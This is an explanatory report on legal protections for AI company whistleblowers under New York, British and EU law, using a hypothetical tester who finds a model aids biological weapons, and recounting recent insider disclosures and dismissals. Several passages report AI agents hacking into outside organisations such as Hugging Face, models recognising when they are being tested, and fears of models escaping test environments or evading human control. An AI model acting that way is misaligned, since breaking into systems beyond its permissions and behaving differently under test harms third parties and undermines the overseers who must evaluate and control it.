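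A dismissal is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the main reason for it, regardless of how long the employee had worked there, and compensation has no upper limit. Within seven days of dismissal, an employee can ask the tribunal to order that their pay continue until the hearing. Lesser forms of retaliation are unlawful if the disclosure materially influenced the employer. Individual managers can also be liable. In Timis v Osipov (2018), the Court of Appeal held two directors personally liable for the losses of a chief executive whose dismissal they had arranged after he made protected disclosures.

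The usual deadline has been three months. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six, but the government planned that change for October 2026 at the earliest, so treating three months as the limit is safest.

Nurses have brought many of the cases most similar to the tester's. Linda Fairhall, a senior nurse in north-east England, repeatedly warned her health trust that a new duty to check patients' medication was overloading community nurses and putting patients at risk. The trust dismissed her. A tribunal found in 2020 that it did so mainly because of her warnings, and an appeal tribunal upheld that ruling in 2021. Like the tester, she was mainly warning about what would happen if managers did not change their plans.

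UK employers can still defeat a whistleblower's claim by showing that they dismissed the worker for how they behaved when raising a concern, not for the concern itself. In Kong v Gulf International Bank (2022), an auditor raised a legitimate concern about a legal agreement, and the bank dismissed her after she questioned a colleague's competence. The Court of Appeal accepted that the bank had acted because of how she treated the colleague. An AI researcher who raises a valid concern about a model but accuses a manager of not caring whether people die could lose on the same ground.

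A British NDA cannot prevent a protected disclosure, because the act makes any such term void. Courts can also allow a breach of confidence in the public interest, even if the company did nothing wrong. In Lion Laboratories v Evans (1984), two former employees gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of the company's breath-testing machines, whose readings helped convict drivers. The Court of Appeal let the newspaper publish on that basis. Internal tests showing that an AI product is dangerous are fairly similar to those documents.

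### Is an unreleased model dangerous enough?

A company could argue under any of these laws that a model on its own servers endangers nobody. In New York, the tester's best reply is that section 740 also covers a "policy", and that a decision to release the model on a set date is a policy. New York courts may borrow the federal factors of likelihood, timing and severity, which favour a report made close to release. An earlier report gives officials more time to act, but it looks more speculative and is harder to defend in court.

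New York's decided cases don't settle what counts as a "substantial and specific danger". One older decision, which Leagle reproduces, held that an employer's failure to check workers' immigration status did not qualify. In Lawlor v. Wymbs (2023), a worker's claim survived an early challenge after the employer let an unmasked visitor into the workplace during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to a later ruling published by New York Courts. The visitor might not have been infected, so the case gives some support for protecting reports of a danger that is only probable. But it concerned a hazard that was already in the building. LawAI reads New York's law as covering significant harm to even one person, which would make the number of likely victims much less of an obstacle than under SB 53.

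The British wording does not require a "specific" danger, but the word "likely" may cause as much trouble. In Kraus v Penna (2003), an appeal tribunal held that it means more probable than not. The Court of Appeal later rejected another part of that decision, but the definition has survived. The act applies when people are likely to be *endangered*, even if they are not likely to be hurt. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground has endangered the children even if none of them picks it up. On that reading, which seems the better one, the researcher needs only to believe that the release will probably expose people to a real risk. If the researcher had to believe that an attack was more likely than not, most reports about AI catastrophes would fail.

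### Which place's law applies

Where the tester works matters more than where the company is based. New York's highest court held in Hoffman v. Parade Publications (2010) that a man who lived and worked in Georgia could not use New York's discrimination laws just because managers in New York had decided to fire him. Section 740 is a different statute, but a court would probably reason similarly, so the employee in San Francisco could not rely on it merely because the company has a Manhattan office.

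Protection under British law also depends mainly on where the person works. The House of Lords held in Lawson v Serco (2006) that unfair dismissal rights normally cover people who work in Great Britain. The Employment Rights Act applies even if the contract is governed by another country's law, so the researcher in London would not lose protection because of a Californian governing-law clause. But if the American parent sued over an NDA in a California court, or cancelled shares under a Delaware stock plan, an American judge would not necessarily follow the British rule that voids such terms.

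### What the recipients can do

New York is building a staff to handle AI reports. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General James announced an AI unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical support to other investigations, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). A separate office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, will receive incident reports from developers and the public, though it does not have to review those from the public. Spangler reports that DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September.

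Neither the attorney general nor DIGIT can block the release in the test case. The attorney general can seek penalties if the company breaks its framework or hides the test result. She might also argue that the release is a public nuisance, using an old doctrine that states have used against opioid makers, but that would be a novel claim about a harm that has not happened. DIGIT can write rules that require more disclosure. A large developer must register with the office to operate in New York, but the office cannot refuse registration because a model is dangerous.

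AISI could probably check the researcher's result quickly, because testing models for biological risks is part of its normal work. But it tests them by agreement with developers, and the government gave it no legal power to demand access or delay a release. It could still warn ministers and press the company to wait.

HSE inspectors can issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity they believe involves a risk of serious personal injury, and ignoring one is a crime. No American recipient of the tester's report has a comparable power over a lawful release. But HSE is used to dealing with scaffolding and chemical plants, and it would be extraordinary for an inspector to halt a frontier model based only on one employee's email. HSE might also lack jurisdiction if the parent company released the model from California. Prescribed persons such as HSE must publish annual figures on the disclosures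 they receive, but the whistleblowing law does not require them to investigate any particular disclosure.

British reforms have mostly addressed other problems. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of protected subjects from April 2026. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has introduced several versions of a bill to create an independent Office of the Whistleblower, and the charity Protect wants employers to have a legal duty to investigate concerns. Either change could help AI workers indirectly. The government also promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Such a bill would be the natural place to make AISI a prescribed person and give it power to act on the reports it receives.

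## The EU AI Act and the Whistleblower Directive

British law protects workers who report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule, while the European Union's main whistleblower law covers only reports of violations. But EU law also requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce severe risks, so a worker who finds a serious danger may have found a violation too.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, imposes legal duties on AI developers. The European Commission enforces it against developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, protects people who report breaches of EU law.

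### How the two laws join

Article 87 of the AI Act links the two laws in a single sentence, under which the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). This protection began on August 2, 2026. Before then, workers were protected only if the problem also broke another EU law that the Directive covered, such as one on product safety or privacy, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). AIWI, a group that supports AI insiders, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is itself a product safety law. That argument could still matter to someone who reported before August 2026.

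A package of amendments to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect six days before the protection began. It mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The delay does not affect developers of general-purpose models, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over them on August 2 as planned. The package does not appear to have changed Article 87.

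Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance with the AI Act. Until then, someone who reports a danger from one of these models may find it harder to identify a breach.

### What the Directive guarantees

The Directive protects anyone who learned of a breach through their work. This includes employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of subcontractors. Former workers qualify, and so do job applicants who discover a breach during recruitment. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and facilitators, who help the reporter in a work-related context. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the two laws for the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, point out that a facilitator must be a person, so an organisation that supports whistleblowers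 does not qualify.

To be protected, whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers. They keep their protection if they turn out to be wrong, but they can face penalties for knowingly reporting something false.

Workers may report inside the company, to a national authority, or both. Governments must encourage workers to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem and they don't fear retaliation, but workers who skip this step keep their protection. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. National authorities also have seven days to acknowledge a report and normally three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

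Unlike most of the American laws, the Directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. It does so in any of these situations:

- The worker reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline.
- The worker reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
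- The worker reasonably believes that going to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

Workers who sue over retaliation have an easier burden of proof under the Directive than under Sarbanes-Oxley. They need to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove it had justified grounds.

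The Directive forbids an unusually long list of retaliatory acts, including blacklisting someone across an industry, cancelling a supplier's contract, damaging someone's reputation on social media and referring them to a psychiatrist. It also forbids causing financial loss, for which workers must receive full compensation. A company that cancelled a whistleblower's vested shares would therefore have trouble arguing that equity falls outside the law.

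Neither an NDA nor an arbitration clause can remove workers' rights under the Whistleblower Directive. Workers are not liable for disclosing confidential information or trade secrets if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Unlike the American trade secret immunity, this rule also covers public disclosures that meet the Directive's conditions.

Classified information is the main exception. The Directive leaves national secrecy laws in place, so an engineer who reveals classified material could face prosecution even if the breach is real. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

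### When a danger counts as a breach

The Directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful under the EU rules it covers, or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of those rules. Workers can report reasonable suspicions, as well as breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

The second half of the definition covers conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Suppose a developer divides the training of one model between two subsidiaries so that neither passes the threshold on paper. Its lawyers might have an argument that this is legal, but it would plainly defeat the threshold's purpose, and an employee could report it.

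An AI model probably doesn't defeat the purpose of the AI Act just by being dangerous, even though one of the act's purposes is a high level of protection for health and safety. The directive's definition of a breach concerns the purpose of particular rules, and the act also aims to support innovation. Workers therefore still need to identify a rule and explain how the company is undermining it. The definition does help workers whose employer has found a loophole in a rule.

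### Gaps and additions in national law

A directive works through national laws and generally cannot impose duties on a private employer by itself. Every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but many did so late. The EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay. In 2024, the Commission reported that several national laws fell short on the subjects they covered and on protection against retaliation.

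Koivula and Koch wrote in mid-2025 that member states had yet to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws, and warned that some might be late. If a national law lists the EU rules it covers and the AI Act is missing, an employer could argue that the law does not protect a worker's report about AI. The worker could reply that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and that national courts must interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as possible. The worker's argument is the better one, but the worker might have to be the first person to make it in court.

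Member states may also protect more than the Directive requires, and some do. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers a danger to the health or safety of any individual, in nearly the same words as the British law. French law protects people who report a threat to the general interest. Workers in either country could be protected for reporting a lawful risk without relying on the AI Act. Ireland matters most for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have important European offices in Dublin. However, Koivula and Koch noted that Ireland had not yet named an official recipient for reports about AI, so a worker there would probably have to go through the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who passes reports on to suitable bodies.

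### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online reporting channel for insiders in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems the office supervises, can use it. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's guidance, which mentions current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. Cleary Gottlieb notes that reports go directly to the AI Office, not to a national authority.

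Workers can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can stay anonymous throughout, even when the AI Office asks them follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

According to AIWI, only three designated staff members receive the reports, and the office needs the reporter's consent before it shares identifying details with third parties. AIWI was impressed that the office had voluntarily accepted the confidentiality standards that bind national authorities, though it acknowledged that outsiders could not check how well they work. (AIWI advised the Commission on the channel, so it is not a neutral judge.)

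AIWI quotes an invitation from the Commission to report possible violations and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". This wording seems to cover risks that break no law. But the Directive protects only reports of a breach, so a worker who takes the invitation literally and describes a danger without mentioning any rule could lose protection. The safest approach is to name the part of the AI Act that the company may be violating, even if the reporter isn't sure.

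The text of the Directive gives people who report to the relevant EU bodies the same protection as people who report to national authorities, although Koivula and Koch expected national reports to carry the strongest protection. A worker who reports to an EU body and may later go to the press should probably also send the report to a national authority. The rule that allows public disclosure after officials fail to act refers to reports made through the national system, so an employer might argue that an unanswered report to the AI Office does not count.

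The AI Office runs two other channels that are easy to confuse with this one.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Suspected breaches of the AI Act by model developers, and by AI systems under the office's supervision | Yes |
| Complaint tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems under the office's exclusive supervision, but not the duties of model developers in Articles 53 to 55 | No |
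| Channel for downstream providers (Article 89) | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | The duties of model developers in Articles 53 to 55 | No |

A consumer could use the complaint tool if a developer's chatbot pretended to be human. But the European Commission excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duty to reduce severe risks. A safety organisation that learned of the tester's result could not use the complaint tool to report a breach of that duty, which makes an insider's report through the whistleblower tool more important.

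It is unclear how many people have used the whistleblower tool. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission annual figures on reports to their own authorities, but this duty does not cover the AI Office.

### The test case under Article 55

None of the four testers works in the EU, so the simplest example to start with is a colleague who does the same job in the company's Dublin office. The company is about to release its model across the EU, where it is capable enough to count as a model with systemic risk.

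Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of such a model to do four things:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks to the EU that may come from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

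The last duty would help the engineer who found that contractors could copy a model's weights with one shared password. It requires adequate security regardless of what the company has promised in its framework, which SB 53 does not.

The tester's case depends on the second duty, which is to mitigate systemic risks. Help with biological weapons is a standard example of such a risk, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents among the harms that developers must address. The company has assessed the risk, but if its managers read the result and release the model unchanged, they seem to have done only half of what Article 55 requires. Following the company's own safety framework is not necessarily a defence, because the duty comes from the act.

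The company would answer that mitigating a risk does not mean eliminating it. Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain, and a developer that had to remove every danger could never release a capable model. The company may also have safeguards that the tester never examined. If the tester studied a version without safeguards, but the released version refuses almost every dangerous request, the company has mitigated the risk.

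The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides some of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a developer must set criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It must define these criteria mainly by what the model can do, justify them, and include a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests. The developer may go ahead with development or release only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withholding the model, and then reassess the risks.

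Under these terms, a developer that releases a model after its test results exceed the limit it set has broken the code, and an employee who knows this has good grounds to suspect an infringement of Article 55. But the company in the test case has followed its framework, so it has presumably judged the risk acceptable under its own criteria. The tester would have to argue that those criteria are too lax to count as mitigation. The AI Office could agree, since a company's signing of the code does not oblige the office to accept the company's criteria, but it would probably hesitate to overrule a detailed and well-argued risk assessment.

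Even so, the tester probably has protection. They only have to show that they had reasonable grounds to report an infringement, not that the AI Office would find one. If the managers have added no safeguards in response to the result, those grounds are strong. If the managers have added several, the tester should test the version the company will release, or at least say in the report which version they tested. A tester who claims that any remaining risk makes a release illegal would have much weaker grounds.

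Another difficulty is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market (Article 2(8), reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory). The company could argue that no breach is possible until release day. But the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur, and a breach expected on a fixed release date should qualify. However, Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether a report of a risk from internal use alone would qualify for protection.

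The tester might also be able to go straight to a newspaper. Once many people have learned to make a weapon with the model's help, nobody can undo that, which fits the Directive's reference to irreversible damage. A court would still ask whether the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. A story about the model failing its biological tests would be much easier to defend than one that printed the model's answers.

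The Code of Practice also gives examples of a healthy risk culture, one of which is that a company does not retaliate against workers who give authorities information they have reasonable grounds to believe about systemic risks. The example refers to risks and not to violations, so on its face it would cover risks that break no law. However, it is only an example of good practice, and workers cannot sue a company for ignoring it. An earlier draft made non-retaliation a separate commitment. Signatories could still write the example into their employment contracts, which would give it legal force.

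### Reporting to Brussels from outside the EU

The AI Office accepts reports from people anywhere in the world. According to AIWI, an employee in California can use the whistleblower tool but does not get the Directive's protection against retaliation. American law provides little of that protection.

California's general whistleblower law does not cover violations of foreign law such as the AI Act, and SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators. The tester would therefore be protected when sending a test result to California's attorney general, but not when sending the same result to EU regulators. If they did both, the company could say that it fired them for the report to the EU. The federal trade secret immunity does not cover reports to foreign regulators either, so the company could also sue the tester for disclosing trade secrets.

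The tester has a better argument if the company's conduct also broke an American law. For example, the company may have violated its published safety framework, which is illegal under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of state-law violations to a "government or law enforcement agency", without expressly limiting this to American agencies. It is unclear whether a court would include the AI Office. AIWI also suggests that American workers may be protected through the SEC if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. They would have to report to the SEC separately.

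For most workers in California, anonymity would be the main protection. It protects them less when only five people have seen the test result, because the company can guess who reported it. A tester in that position would be safer reporting to the state attorney general and asking the office to contact EU regulators. The attorney general might refuse, since SB 53 does not mention sharing reports with foreign authorities, but the tester's report would still be protected.

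Koivula and Koch say the Directive covers people who work outside the EU on an EU employment contract, as well as people who work in the EU on a foreign one. An engineer in San Francisco employed by an AI company's Irish subsidiary might therefore have rights in Ireland, but enforcing them against an American parent company could be slow and expensive.

The contractor in New York has no protection for a report to Brussels, because the state's law protects only reports to American public bodies. The researcher in London is better off, since the AI Office should count as a reasonable recipient under British law once the researcher has told the employer. The engineer with a security clearance should not send the AI Office any classified material.

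### What the Commission can do with a report

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had powers that no American recipient of the tester's report has over a frontier model. Wilson Sonsini lists them:

- demand information and documents
- obtain access to the model and evaluate it
- require the developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk
- in serious cases, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model
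- impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The Commission can fine a company that does not comply with a "request" to withdraw a model. A developer with €30 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €900 million. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, under rules in force since August 10. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces these rules.

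Still, the AI Office may well be too slow to stop the release in the test case. If the tester reports a week before release, the model could be on the market before the office decides whether it can handle the case. The office also prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers only if those fail. It is also small for its task. Pisonero Hernández reported before the enforcement powers began that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Its powers apply only in the EU, so the company could withdraw the model there and keep selling it everywhere else.

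The Commission has begun to use these powers. It first demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the case that California officials decided was below their reporting threshold. An Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

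Formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

The AI Act's research exemption may decide these cases. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply because the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption covers only work done before a model is put on the market, so the Commission's position looks stronger if the model was already on the market when the company tested it, and weaker if nobody outside the company had used it.

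If the lawyers are right, an employee who warns the AI Office that an unreleased model could escape from its test environment may be reporting something the act does not cover. The employee would still have a fair claim to protection for now, because the Commission appears to think such a failure could be a breach, and it would be hard to call a worker unreasonable for agreeing with the regulator. But if the EU's courts later adopt the lawyers' reading, workers who report the same problem after that would find it much harder to show reasonable grounds.

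## How AI company insiders have raised concerns since 2024

Few of the best-known disclosures by AI company insiders since 2024 have gone to an official recipient such as the SEC or an attorney general. Insiders have mostly written to their own managers and boards, talked to journalists, or published statements under their own names. In the United States, someone who goes to the press or social media about a dangerous model has almost no legal protection.

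### Boards, senators and attorneys general

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, says he wrote a memo urging the company to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, particularly Chinese ones. He says he shared it with the board after a major security incident, and that human resources then gave him an official warning (interview summarised in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). He also says OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him again (*OpenAI #8*).

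No law clearly protected the memo in 2024, because weak security at a private company usually broke no rule. The same memo would have a better chance of protection under SB 53 if the company had promised stronger security in its framework. The brainstorming document would still be unprotected, because outside researchers are not official recipients.

Other insiders contacted officials. After the 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, five senators asked the company how it was meeting its public safety commitments, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Shane Jones of Microsoft took his concerns about violent and sexualised pictures from the company's image generator to the Senate and to the Federal Trade Commission, which could not have protected him from retaliation. AIWI reports that the product stayed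 on the market but that some of its safety features have since changed.

A group of former OpenAI employees wrote an open letter to California's attorney general, arguing that the company's planned move to a for-profit structure threatened its nonprofit mission (Goldman, in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The attorney general supervises charities in the state, so he had real influence over the plan. He later obtained a binding agreement with OpenAI on safety reviews, though outsiders can't tell how much the letter contributed.

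### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI.

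Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. On October 5 he told a New York City Council hearing that leading companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals nobody gave them. He called the companies "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

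Coxon, whom reporters call a whistleblower, probably made no protected disclosure. He alleged no violation by his employer, and SB 53 does not protect posts on social media. The City Council is a better recipient than social media because New York's section 740 counts elected local bodies as public bodies. But that section would help him only if he had worked in New York, and it requires a specific danger. He described a general one.

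He may not have needed protection, since he had already given up his job and a warning about the industry's direction need not reveal a trade secret. A colleague who wanted to stay at Anthropic could report one of his points at much less risk. If a developer presented test results as proof that its model was safe, without disclosing that the model had recognised the tests, the statement might be misleading. An employee in California could report that to the attorney general as a violation of SB 53.

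### The dismissals at OpenAI

On September 1, 2026, The Information published an article about OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly uses a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that security staff called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, reportedly with disappearing messages switched on. OpenAI fired all three researchers at the start of October.

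OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

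The researchers deny leaking to The Information, and each gives a different account of what the company told them. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two co-authors who also support whistleblowers, Koch (2026) quotes the researchers' statement that they did not believe they had engaged with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs".

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
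|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened the email by accident and reported this within minutes |
| Mikita Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He worked on the commitment with senior executives and the board, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

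Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, and Korbak says the company gave him its reason only orally. Many people use disappearing messages for privacy, but here they erased a record that might have settled the question. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

The researchers set out their case on October 8 in a four-page letter, which they also made public. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

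On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three people it fired had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by November 13 (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply.

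The lawmakers also said, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees reported internally, as most laws encourage, and correctly identified a weakness before it caused serious trouble. But a conversation with an executive does not trigger the duties to follow up and inform directors that come with SB 53's anonymous channel.

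The three researchers might have a claim under California law if they had also warned a manager. They had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep AI systems open to scrutiny, and a warning that a particular model could evade human control might qualify under SB 53. If one of them could show that such a warning contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI, which could not meet it with a general reference to misconduct. But if OpenAI fired them only for messages to Greenblatt or METR, whistleblower law would probably not protect them. California generally bars employers from demanding workers' personal messages, but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct. Workers generally have three years to sue under the state's general whistleblower law.

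### The companies' case for confidentiality

Frontier developers have good reasons to control what their staff tell outsiders. A short description of a new model design could save a competitor or a foreign government months of work, and details of a dangerous test result could help an attacker. The threat of espionage is also real enough to explain some suspicion. Free Press Journal reported that weeks before the dismissals, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

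Safety staff need unusually wide access to do their work, and a company that cannot trust them with secrets may show them less. An employee who sends material to a friend at a safety organisation also decides alone what is sensitive, and may get it wrong. These arguments against outside disclosure are strong when the recipient is a journalist or an outside researcher, but much weaker when it is an attorney general whose office must keep the report confidential.

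Companies' measures against leaks can also expose people with legitimate concerns. AIWI describes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages. The team used it to compare news articles based on leaks with internal records and work out which employees had seen the information.

### Safety reports as part of the job

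Korbak's defence that he was doing his job raises an old problem in whistleblower law, because courts have sometimes held that employees who were only doing their jobs had not made a protected disclosure. In Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management (2001), the Federal Circuit denied protection to reports that federal employees made through normal channels as part of their normal duties. Congress reversed this in 2012, but federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing still face an extra burden of proof. In Robertson v. Bell Helicopter Textron (1994), another appeals court ruled against a contract administrator who had questioned charges to the government, because questioning charges was his job and he had never told the company that he suspected anything illegal.

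California's general law and New York's section 740 avoid this problem by expressly covering reports made as part of the job. SB 53 has no such provision, but a court could hardly exclude these reports, because SB 53's danger rule protects only people whose job is to deal with risk.

The remaining difficulty is proving that a disclosure led to a dismissal. A tester might send managers forty worrying results in a year, which makes it hard to show which report contributed if the company then dismisses the tester. Managers can say that they treated all the reports as routine work, or that they objected to how the tester did the job, much as the bank did in Kong v Gulf International Bank. A tester who wants legal protection should put the concern in a separate message, describe the danger and call it a safety disclosure.

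### Talking to outside evaluators

Developers now rely on outside evaluators to reassure the public and the government. When Rep. Casar asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, the company cited assessments by METR and Redwood Research, among other material, according to a follow-up letter from his office. Koch notes that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord two days before the dismissals. The accord commits companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but President Trump described its commitments only as "morally binding".

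METR is a private nonprofit, so it is not a permitted recipient under SB 53, California's general whistleblower law or section 740. This does not matter when an employee tells METR only what the company has agreed to share. But if METR asked whether OpenAI had monitored every test, and the employee knew it had not, a complete answer might reveal more than managers wanted. Those statutes would not protect the employee for giving it. If a scientist at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the same question, SB 53 could protect the answer as a report to a federal authority, provided the danger was serious enough.

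British law could protect an employee who answers METR fully if the employee had already raised the problem with a manager and METR was a reasonable choice of recipient. American legislators could provide similar protection by adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients for protected disclosures. Companies would lose little secrecy if the evaluators had to keep the information confidential.

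The evaluators' staff are also in a weak position. California's general law prohibits METR from punishing an employee who reports a client's violation to the state, but it does not require the client to keep working with METR. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending or narrowing METR's access.

### What the studies can show

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how past whistleblowers fared. Its 30 cases were drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The results are ranges because the public record was sometimes inconclusive.

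| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Employer unjustly dismissed them | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |

These figures do not represent the odds for a typical whistleblower because, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, their sample favours famous and successful cases. People who warn a manager and get the problem fixed rarely become famous, and neither do people whom everyone ignores. All 30 people in the sample reported wrongdoing, so the study cannot show what happens to those who report a lawful risk.

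Moral motives played a part in at least 26 of the cases, and money in eight. Only four people had used a process that could have paid them, so the sample may understate how much rewards matter. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, possibly a larger share than the SEC pays. This could help expose violations, but people who reported a lawful risk would receive nothing, because there would be no fine to share.

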